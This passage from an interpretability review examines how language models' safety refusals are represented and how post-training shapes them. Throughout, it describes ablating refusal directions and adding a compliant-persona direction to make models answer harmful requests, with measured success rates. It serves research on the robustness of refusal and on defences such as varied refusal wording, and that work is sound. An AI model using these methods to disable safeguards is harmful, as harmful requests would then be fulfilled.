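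Ablation gave a different result. The table shows the percentage of refusals of unsuitable requests that each ablation removed. The mixed direction comes from pooled examples of all 11 kinds.

| Model | Each single direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 14 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 to 39 | 70 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 to 74 | 87 |

Geometry may explain why mixing helps. If 11 unit vectors have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, their average has a similarity of √(6/11), or about 0.74, with each. Ablating one vector removes 0.5², or 25%, of the squared length of any other, while ablating the average removes 55% of the squared length of every vector. Ablating an average direction can therefore weaken every kind of refusal, even if none uses exactly that direction.

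Joad and colleagues found a similar structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, and a larger number of specialized features shaped the style. The distinct directions therefore relied largely on shared features. A single ablation could still remove most refusals, so the variety did not make refusal robust.

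The low figures for single directions are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' result for Llama 3 8B, where one direction accounted for nearly all refusals of harmful requests. The test sets differ, since Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to safety. But their general safety direction removed only 14% of refusals in the pooled test, yet they also report that ablating it made safety refusals collapse. Both results can be true only if few of the refusals in the pooled test were of the kind that collapsed. The selection method probably matters too, because Arditi and colleagues searched specifically for the candidate direction that worked best when ablated.

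### Smaller directions that feed the main one

Some directions affect refusal only for certain kinds of prompt. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training on prompts designed to get around its refusals, using SFT in one version and DPO in another. They then compared activations before and after training, a form of model diffing. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and split the change it described into orthogonal directions, ordered by the size of the change along each.

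The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it ended refusal completely. Smaller directions responded to features of the prompt, such as a hypothetical framing or an explicit mention of ChatGPT, which is common in role-playing attacks. After one of these smaller directions was removed, the model stopped refusing attacks that place a harmful request in an imaginary scenario and ask for a cheerful opening, but it still refused the other types.

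In this model, the smaller directions widened the range of prompts that triggered refusal, but they all worked through the main direction, so they provided no backup if it was removed. They also added weaknesses, since the model had partly learned to refuse the typical wording of known attacks and could miss the same request in different words. Pan and colleagues studied extra training on top of a finished chat model, so the directions that Meta's own post-training created may be organized differently.

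### Persona and refusal

Refusal can also fail when nobody edits the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. They added it in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

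| Intervention | Llama refusal rate | Qwen refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. Adding the refusal direction back in an early layer did not restore refusal, while adding it in late layers restored up to 65.5% in Llama. Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate, meaning that the model still computes the decision to refuse but the late layers do not express it.

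The evidence for a late gate is weaker than it appears from the table. Removing the persona direction in the same layer where Zhong and Li added it mostly undoes their intervention, so the recovery to 96.8% is expected. The results for removal two layers later are more informative, because they show that the persona signal's effect was still reversible at that point. But Zhong and Li added the signal late in the network, so it could hardly have acted early. A persona that arises naturally from a prompt might affect refusal in earlier layers.

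Adding the persona was also much less selective than ablating the refusal direction. With the persona added, 42.2% of Llama's answers bypassed refusal and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded, so a large part of the fall in refusal reflects damage to the model. Still, only 1.0% of the intact model's answers bypassed refusal, far fewer than with the persona added. A safeguard that protected only the refusal direction would therefore not block this second way of disabling refusal.

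## Comparing refusal inside base models and their chat versions

The refusal-direction experiments described so far edited chat models. Repeating them on base models can show whether post-training creates refusal or strengthens something that pretraining had already produced.

Ablating the chat model's refusal direction should have different effects under the two possibilities. If post-training adds a new mechanism beside the base model's own tendency to decline, ablating that mechanism should leave the older tendency in place, so the refusal rate should fall to roughly the base model's level. If post-training instead strengthens one existing signal until nearly every refusal depends on it, ablating that signal could push the rate below the base model's.

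### Base models that refuse

Many base models refuse harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not. In a 2024 experiment with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already refusing mainly harmful ones. The experiment counted refusals by keyword matching, so it may have missed some that the base models worded differently.

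The chat models' refusal directions worked in the base versions of Gemma and Qwen. Adding them raised refusals of harmful requests to more than 88%, and ablating them removed nearly all refusals. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction also caused refusals, but ablation barely changed the base model's refusal rate. Ablating the base model's direction also failed to remove refusals in its chat version, Vicuna 7B, but ablating Vicuna's own direction did remove them.

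Refusal was therefore easy to ablate in Gemma and Qwen before post-training, but in the LLaMA 1 family only afterwards. LLaMA 1's base model produced many weak answers, sometimes just repeating the instruction, so some of its "refusals" may have been a different behavior from Vicuna's.

Arditi and colleagues had looked for the same signal without intervening on the models. For four pairs of models, they took the chat model's refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of the base and chat versions. In both, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They concluded that post-training repurposes an existing representation. This measurement shows only that the base model carries the signal, which could represent harm without causing refusals, so the causal evidence comes from the ablations in Gemma and Qwen.

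### Chatbot answers in the pretraining data

Base models may refuse because their pretraining data contains chatbot refusals. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, whose answers had by then spread across the web. Qwen2's developers pretrained it on text written by earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions being followed, though it is not known whether they did the same for Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. A base model pretrained in these ways may have already learned part of what models normally learn in SFT.

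LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long moral explanations. When the researchers added its own refusal direction, it often answered that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public, refused 13% of harmful requests. Some refusal can evidently come from ordinary text, in which people often say they can't help with something.

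The evidence for a shared refusal direction is less secure because it comes from the two models that may have learned from chatbot text. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2 9B, so the difference between them may not be due to the data.

### Ablation in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three models with the same pretraining: the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's Instruct version, and a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They computed a refusal direction for each model, ablated it on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

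| Requests and intervention | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 21 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful, base direction ablated | 17 | 99 | 95 |
| Harmful, SFT direction ablated | – | 79 | 36 |
| Harmful, Instruct direction ablated | – | – | 1 |
| Harmless, none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| Harmless, SFT direction added | – | 100 | 98 |
| Harmless, Instruct direction added | – | – | 100 |

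Ablating each model's own refusal direction removes 19% of the base model's refusals, 20% of the SFT model's and 99% of the Instruct model's. Their refusal rates fall by 4, 20 and 97 percentage points, respectively. By either measure, refusal is most fragile in the Instruct model, which is the clearest direct evidence so far that post-training can make refusal easier to ablate.

This evidence comes from one model family, though, and the base model's loss was four answers, too few to distinguish from no effect. Du and colleagues also counted refusals by keyword, and they did not test general ability after the ablations, so their results don't measure selectivity.

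After ablation, the Instruct model refused 1% of the time, compared with 21% for the intact base model. This suggests that nearly all refusals had come to depend on one signal, and that post-training had not added a second mechanism beside the first. But post-training also teaches a model to answer requests, which alone may have eliminated some of the base model's refusals. The two models' prompt formats also differed.

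The SFT model is Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's base model on the institute's own data. Unlike OLMo 2's checkpoints, it is not an intermediate stage of the Instruct model, so the jump from 20% to 99% does not show what happens between SFT and the end of post-training.

Ablating the SFT model's direction removed 63% of the Instruct model's refusals but only 20% of the SFT model's own. Du and colleagues therefore probably did find a direction that matters for refusal. They suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse in general, which would explain both why it kept most of its refusals after ablation and why adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. They also suggest that DPO reduced this inclination in the Instruct model, but this is speculative because the two models come from different pipelines.

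### Why a direction may transfer only one way

Du and colleagues also tested base directions in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Intact | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 |

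The paper concludes that the base direction transfers poorly in all three families, but its ablation results for Qwen do not support this. Ablating the base direction removed 85% of refusals, compared with 95% for the chat model's own direction. The addition results fit the conclusion better. Adding the base direction raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%, while adding the chat model's own direction raised them to 68%.

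The 2024 experiment also included Gemma and Qwen, with compatible results. In Gemma, the chat direction controls refusal in the base model, but the base direction has little effect in the chat model. In Qwen, ablating either model's direction affects refusal in the other.

One possible explanation is that the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless requests captures both harm and refusal in a chat model, because the model refuses almost every harmful request. In a base model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, the difference would mostly capture harm.

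An invented example shows how this could make transfer one-sided. Let the first coordinate measure harm and the second refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is (3, 1) in the base model and (1, 3) in the chat model. Ablating the base direction from the chat model's vector leaves

(1, 3) − 0.6 × (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4)

so 80% of the refusal signal survives. Ablating the chat direction from the base model's vector leaves

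(3, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 3) = (2.4, −0.8)

and the refusal signal is gone. Both models use the same refusal coordinate, yet only the chat direction is a good tool for removing it.

In the example, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Du and colleagues report a very low similarity between the base and Instruct directions in Llama, so post-training may have done more there than change the balance between two fixed signals. They also took those directions from different token positions, which could lower the similarity. Different positions can't explain the failure in Gemma, where both directions came from the same layer and position.

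If this explanation is right, a failure to transfer is weak evidence that post-training created a new mechanism. A base model may already use the chat model's refusal signal, but so rarely that averaging over harmful requests mostly captures something else.

### Truthfulness and factual knowledge

The direction that separates true from false statements changes much less during post-training. Du and colleagues computed it in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found high cosine similarities. They then used the base model's direction to classify statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations. Across six sets of statements, accuracy ranged from 81% to 99% and was never more than 2.3 points lower than with the Instruct model's own direction.

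The base model's truthfulness direction also controlled the Instruct model's answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted a truthfulness direction to switch the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change. On statements about which country a city is in, the share was 0.90 with the base direction and 0.88 with the Instruct model's own. The two shares differed by at most 0.04 on the other sets of statements, and results for Mistral 7B were similar.

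The poor transfer of refusal in Llama therefore doesn't come from a general problem with moving directions between base and chat models. But the comparison is somewhat uneven. Base and chat models both sort statements into true and false, and Du and colleagues gave them the same four worked examples in the tests that switched answers. For refusal, the models had different prompt formats and very different starting refusal rates.

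Factual knowledge also stayed in the same places. Du and colleagues mapped which layers and token positions mattered when Llama judged a fact, and the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Copying internal states from the base model into a post-trained model almost always transferred the fact, while copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

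Post-trained models tend to be more confident than base models. Du and colleagues tested whether this difference comes from "entropy neurons", which adjust confidence without changing which token is most probable. In every pair of base and post-trained models, at least 8 of the top 10 entropy neurons were the same and had nearly the same properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence.

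### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Comparing single directions can miss changes elsewhere in the network. Model diffing can search more broadly, often with sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues used to break activations down into features. The features form a large learned dictionary, and many of them correspond to a recognizable topic or type of text. In a common version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

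x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The decoder W_dec then adds up the vectors of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The b terms are fixed offsets. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. If the offsets are zero and two features with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have scores of 2 and 1, the reconstruction is (2, 1, 1).

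A crosscoder extends this to two models. It learns one set of scores but gives each feature two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model. A feature whose base vector has near-zero length appears to exist only in the chat model. Counting such features seems like a direct way to measure how many features post-training created.

Early crosscoders exaggerated that number because they encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds up each active feature's score times the combined length of its two vectors. Suppose both models contain a concept with a score of 1 and a vector of length 1. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared feature, and also 1 + 1 = 2 for a base-only feature plus a separate chat-only copy. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, a concept that both models have can appear to be new in the chat model.

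*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found such duplicates, including base-only and chat-only features whose vectors pointed in the same direction. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labeled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. An alternative called BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the length of their vectors, so representing a concept with duplicates uses two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way were genuine, so post-training does create some features, but far fewer than the L1 crosscoder suggested.

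Feature dictionaries have other limitations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 30% of the features in large sparse autoencoders matched when training was repeated from a different random start. The paper also points out that crosscoders assume individual features can explain the difference between two models. A change in when a model uses several existing features together would be hard to see.

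### Old features with a new role in refusal

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested whether a dictionary learned from a base model is enough to describe its chat version. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat models' activations. Reconstruction was only 7 to 8% worse on chat activations and chat data than on the base model's own. The drop was especially small for Qwen2.5, and they attribute this to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

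This could happen because base and chat activations are nearly identical. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the two differed substantially, about 13 to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the base and chat activations, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed. The base and chat models also activated different features. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that post-training changes when features are active but leaves the set of available features the same.

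For refusal, they used Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 dictionary features that responded most to harmful rather than harmless requests in the chat model, and separately the 64 that did so in the base model. From each set they built the closest match to the chat model's refusal direction. They then ablated each match on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe.

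| Source of the 64 features | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safety score after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |

Only five features were on both lists. Ablating the direction built from the chat model's list reduced safety about as much as ablating the true refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training repurposes existing features for refusal.

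These results support reuse of the base model's structure but do not rule out new structure. A cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, and the other 74% could include structure that post-training created. That 26% is still far above chance, since 64 random vectors in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would account for at most about 3% on average. The small overlap between the lists may partly reflect prompt format, because only the chat model's prompts used a template.

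The reused features may also differ from the harmfulness signal that base models already carry. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a dictionary from the Qwen3 1.7B base model to the refusal direction of its instruct version. Several features were related to the style of refusals, but only one had the causal effect. It promotes the word "As", which often opens refusals in Qwen models ("As an AI..."). The study compared refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so this result may not hold for safety refusals.

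### What a model represents and what it does with it

Post-training could leave a model's information about a request unchanged and alter only how that information affects the answer. *Represented but misread* tested this distinction on judgments other than refusal. One task was judging whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. A simple classifier reading the activations at the end of the prompt separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every base model, but several of those models' answers did not reflect the difference.

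The study scored answers by sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing, negative when a model ranks true and false statements in the wrong order, and at most 4.54 in this test. SFT raised the score from 0.80 to 3.36 for the OLMo 2 7B base model and from −0.88 to 4.54 for the Apertus 1.5 8B base model. The base models already had the information, and SFT trained them to use it.

To find where this happened, the study copied internal states from the SFT model into the base model at chosen points in the prompt. Halfway through the network, copying only the states after the statement repaired the answers, from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, on a subset of the statements. The model prepares its answer at these later positions. Other work cited in the study finds that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the chat template's tokens, which also come between the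 request and the answer. Zhao and colleagues also found the refusal signal at the end of that template.

The improvement depended on training changes in the lower half of the network, not only on a final output step. It disappeared when the study combined the first 16 of the base model's 32 layers with the upper layers of the SFT model. In OLMo 2, training also changed the representation of the statement itself. Copying only the SFT model's states for the statement, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the improvement.

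Post-training does not always help models use information they already have. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, post-training lowered the sensitivity of their answers by 0.34 on average across six model families, although classifiers could still recover the right answer from the activations. A training experiment suggests that a small amount of data can change this. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 raised its sensitivity on separate newspaper texts to 2.18, compared with −0.06 without them. On chat messages, the same training lowered sensitivity from 0.04 to −0.58, because the signs of AI authorship in news were misleading there.

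If refusal works in the same way, post-training mainly changes how a model acts on information it already has about harm. An ablation could then break the connection between that information and refusal without removing the information, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest happens in chat models. But a connection that depends on many layers could still be hard to break. How fragile it is depends on whether all of its routes pass through one signal, as they appear to in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but not in the Tülu SFT model.

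Some kinds of post-training may also rely more on the base model's existing abilities than others. Venhoff and colleagues compared nine base models with versions trained to reason at length. They let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model to decide when to push it toward behaviors such as checking a result. This hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with RL, but only 11% when it was trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while this kind of SFT adds new ones.

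The contrast is less sharp in large models, since the hybrid closed 15 to 20% of the gap for the SFT models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematical reasoning also takes many steps, whereas a refusal can be decided in the first few words. Still, the result is a reason not to treat post-training as a single process when asking whether refusal is new or inherited.

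## How ablation effects change across post-training stages in OLMo 2

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured how much ablation reduces refusal in five published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the models after SFT, after DPO and after a first round of RL, and the final Instruct model.

According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), this model's SFT data contained 866,138 prompts, and a fixed rule rather than a learned reward model graded the answers in RL. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the SFT and DPO stages on other base models. They note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that safety examples enter during SFT and that the RL rounds add none.

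### Refusal before and after ablation at each checkpoint

Labunets computed a refusal direction for each checkpoint by comparing 60 harmful requests with harmless ones, and then ablated it. The base model refused few of the harmful requests, and ablation made almost no difference. Before ablation, the four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them, but ablation removed far fewer refusals from the SFT model than from the other three. Because these four started from about the same refusal rate, they rank the same by absolute and relative loss.

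The direction hardly changed after SFT, but how much refusal depended on it did. At each later checkpoint, the direction had a similar length and pointed almost the same way as in the final model. The ablation results fit two explanations. The SFT model may have had other signals that kept it refusing once the direction was removed, or DPO may have reduced the model's general tendency to refuse, as Du and colleagues suggested for Llama.

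The null result for the base model applies only to directions found by this method. Base versions of Gemma and Qwen had directions that controlled their refusals, so OLMo 2's base model may have a mechanism that averaging over 60 requests missed.

Other models show a similar order across stages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues' ablation removed a fifth of the SFT version's refusals and nearly all of the Instruct version's. This evidence is only partly independent, because OLMo 2's post-training adapts the recipe of their SFT model, Tülu 3, so the two SFT models learned to refuse from similar data. In Olmo 3 7B, harmful answering also became much easier to prune after DPO than after SFT, although harmful answering is the opposite of refusal.

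### Why the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO

The DPO checkpoint differs from the SFT checkpoint in its training objective, its data and its total number of updates. Any of these could have made refusal easier to ablate. The change was already present in the DPO model, so RL is not needed to explain it. Labunets used the same 60 requests to compute each direction and to test it, which biases the test in favor of the ablation and doesn't measure how well the direction works on new requests.

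A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one SFT checkpoint, some with DPO and others with the same amount of extra SFT on the preferred answers from the same preference pairs. Ablating components in each copy and testing it on unseen requests would show whether the DPO objective changes the effects of ablation or whether only the additional training does.

Later stages don't necessarily change every behavior in the same direction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up in SFT. DPO and RL strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally persisted. The paper compared the models' behavior and did not use ablation.

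*The Alignment Veto* (2025) attributes one kind of refusal specifically to DPO. In the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, ablating the refusal direction in one layer at a time removed 80 to 100% of refusals on questions about cultural knowledge. But in the one layer where refusals disappeared completely, ablating random directions removed 88% of them on average, a difference of two or three answers out of 20. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the refusal direction.

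### How identical openings could concentrate refusal

Labunets also suggests that refusal comes to depend on so few directions because refusals in training data tend to start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", whatever the request. Training on them would then push the model's activations the same way each time.

Consider a single refusal whose first token is r. The training loss for that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gives it. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For the activation at the last layer, it is

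g = Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, and Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, toward w_r and away from the vectors of tokens that currently have high probability. If every refusal opens with the same token, w_r is the same for requests about fraud and weapons, so the two updates share a large part.

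To measure how concentrated a set of updates is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix M and computes the stable rank:

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖_2²

The stable rank (sr) of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. It is 1 when all the rows lie on one line and k when they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. Removing the strongest direction removes 1/sr of the sum, which is all of it at a stable rank of 1 and a quarter at 4.

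For example, suppose two opening words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model gives each a probability of 0.2, and all other words contribute nothing. A refusal that starts with the first word has the gradient (0.2, 0.2) − (1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.2), and one that starts with the second has (0.2, −0.8). Two refusals with the same opening give two identical rows and a stable rank of 1. With different openings, the squared entries add up to 1.36, of which 1 lies along the strongest direction, so the stable rank is 1.36, which is below 2 because the two gradients are not perpendicular.

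For the opening words alone, the calculation is simpler. Give each refusal a row with a 1 in the column for its first word and zeros elsewhere. Labunets proved that the stable rank of this matrix is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening:

| 80 refusals | Most common opening | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All start the same way | 80 | 80/80 = 1 |
| 60 share an opening | 60 | 80/60 = 1.33 |
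| Four openings, equally common | 20 | 80/20 = 4 |

In the second row, the stable rank is the same whether the other 20 refusals share one opening or have 20 different ones. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset would therefore barely raise the stable rank, and a larger increase requires the most common opening to become rarer.

### From training text to activations

The lemma describes the training text, but ablation acts on activations in the middle of the network. Labunets derived a limit on how much the stable rank can change on the way back through a layer. If the layer acts as one fixed linear map, the stable rank can grow or shrink by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches a vector. A real layer acts differently on each request, so this assumption does not hold exactly. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. One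 map Labunets fitted to the data had a κ of about 15, which would allow a more than 200-fold change.

Labunets paired 80 harmful requests with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings, then computed the gradients in the final model without training it. The gradients had a higher stable rank when the refusals had more openings, and in all nine settings the stable rank was about twice as high in a middle layer as in the last one. The variety in the text therefore persisted in the gradients through backpropagation.

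In a second test, Labunets compared the activation changes that one small training step would cause with the model's existing refusal signal. Each harmful request has its own version of the refusal direction, which is the request's activation minus the average harmless activation. Steps toward a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps toward harmful answers or random English words moved them the other way. For refusals, the activation changes and the per-request refusal directions both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, even though each set covered 60 requests.

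Beyond the average direction, the match was only partial. In the middle layer, the overlap depended more on which set of requests Labunets used than on whether the target answer was a refusal. The training steps also started from the finished model, so they show what more refusal training would do to it, which may differ from how the original training built the direction.

Labunets then checked whether ablation has less effect when stable rank is higher. The test used nine groups of 80 requests that the model refused, taken from a dataset that supplies a written refusal for each request. The groups differed in how many different openings their written refusals had. Groups with more openings had a higher stable rank in the model's activations, and ablation removed slightly fewer of the model's refusals in those groups. But the groups contained different requests, and requests that draw varied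 refusals may themselves be more varied. A single direction would then fit them less well, regardless of how the refusals begin. The openings of the model's own refusals also varied much less than those of the written ones.

### Training a model on varied refusals

The most direct test kept the requests the same and changed only the refusals. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the final OLMo 2 model normally answered and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them. Each copy's refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, spread as evenly as possible across the questions. The formula above gives maximum stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for these sets of openings. For each copy, Labunets used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies started from similar refusal rates.

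Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank in their activations and lost fewer refusals when Labunets ablated the refusal direction. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 fewer refusals on 40 questions) in the copy trained on 8 openings, and by at most 37.5 points (15 fewer) in the copy trained on 16. This gap could be chance, so the trend across all five copies is better evidence. In both copies, the effect of ablation peaked within a narrow stretch of training and then declined, so comparing them at a later point could have given a different result.

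This is evidence that varied refusals can make refusal harder to ablate, but only in one 1-billion-parameter model and with harmless questions. Each copy also started from a model that already refused harmful requests, so the new refusals may have partly reused an existing direction. Labunets removed only one direction at a time and did not test whether removing several would cancel the benefit. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in larger chat models suggest that more than one direction can matter. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

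The mechanism also doesn't explain why the SFT model kept more of its refusals than the later checkpoints did, and that question is still open. All of these models had largely the same stable ranks across layers, so refusal was about equally concentrated in each. The derivation covers only supervised training on refusals, not DPO or RL, which have different objectives.

### Twelve models trained on the same recipe

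Labunets studied one training run, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how much ablation results vary between models trained with the same recipe. They took three 1-billion-parameter base models, pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, and put each through SFT and DPO four times, with a different seed each time. The pretraining seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data, while the post-training seed changes only the order of the examples.

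Chang and colleagues chose the layer and token position of the refusal direction in two ways, separately for each of the 12 models and once for all of them. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that the models did not refuse, with the range over the four models from each pretraining run.

| Pretraining run | Intact | Ablated, location chosen per model | Ablated, same location for all |
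|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 95–97 | 43–51 |
| 2 | 28–30 | 80–98 | 92–95 |
| 3 | 27–28 | 88–98 | 90–95 |

When the location was chosen separately for each model, ablation removed 72% to 97% of refusals. When all models shared one location, it removed 87% to 94% of refusals in the models from runs 2 and 3 but only 25% to 34% in those from run 1. Refusal in the run 1 models was just as easy to ablate at a different location, so a researcher who tested only the shared location would wrongly conclude that run 1 had made refusal much more robust to ablation.

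The location chosen for each model was not always the most effective one. In one model from run 2, the chosen location left 80% of requests unrefused, while the shared location left 95%. In five of the 12 models, no direction passed all the usual selection tests, so Chang and colleagues dropped the limit on how much the ablation may change behavior on harmless requests. Damage to the models does not explain the results. At most 0.5% of the ablated models' answers to plain harmful requests were incoherent or could not be scored by the judge model. In the three models where Chang and colleagues tried ablating a random direction, the share of unrefused requests changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

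Each model was also tested with a direction taken from another model. A direction from a model with the same pretraining run but a different post-training seed was at least 81% as effective as the model's own, while one from a different pretraining run had almost no effect.

That failure makes sense because two networks that start from different random weights use different coordinates, so the same list of numbers means something different in each. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that best lined up the two models' activations on the same text. After rotation, the borrowed direction was on average 90% as effective as the model's own, and it met their preset standard in 11 of the 12 models. Three separately trained base models had apparently developed similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates. For run 1, the rotation seems to have relied heavily on the chat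 template's tokens, which appear in every prompt.

Repeating post-training from the same pretraining run with the examples in a different order produced nearly the same refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. The base model and the training data together seem to determine this direction. This fits the evidence that post-training builds on existing structure, although Chang and colleagues did not test whether the base models already used these directions to refuse.

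All five checkpoints in Labunets's comparison descend from one base model, so differences between pretraining runs do not confound it. But the gap between SFT and DPO could vary in size from run to run. Chang and colleagues ablated their models only after DPO, so their results do not show whether it does.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models either with RL or by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) ablated refusal directions in three distilled models and in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with RL. During post-training, OpenAI also taught GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies before answering.

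The table gives refusal rates on 487 harmful and borderline requests. The last column gives the average harmfulness score, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer), on 24 requests that all four models refused when intact. The ranges cover results for two versions of the direction, one computed from the end of the prompt and one from the reasoning.

| Model | Refused, intact | Refused, ablated | Harmfulness after ablation |
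|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4–10.1% | 0.29–0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9–4.1% | 0.71–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5–8.5% | 0.50–0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5–7.0% | 0.52–0.56 |

The RL-trained model lost at least 92% of its refusals, making it as easy to ablate as the others by that measure. The harmfulness scores are less clear-cut. A score near 0.5 usually came from a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, which the refusal rate hides because it is based on the average score over repeated answers. Some low scores also reflect damage to the model, because Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished answers as 0. GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its answers after ablation with one version of the direction, up from 2% when intact.

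Ablation typically lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5 to 30% in relative terms, much more than the losses Arditi and colleagues saw in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. The longer, harder tests may account for part of the difference. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the only RL-trained model was larger than the others and came from a different developer.

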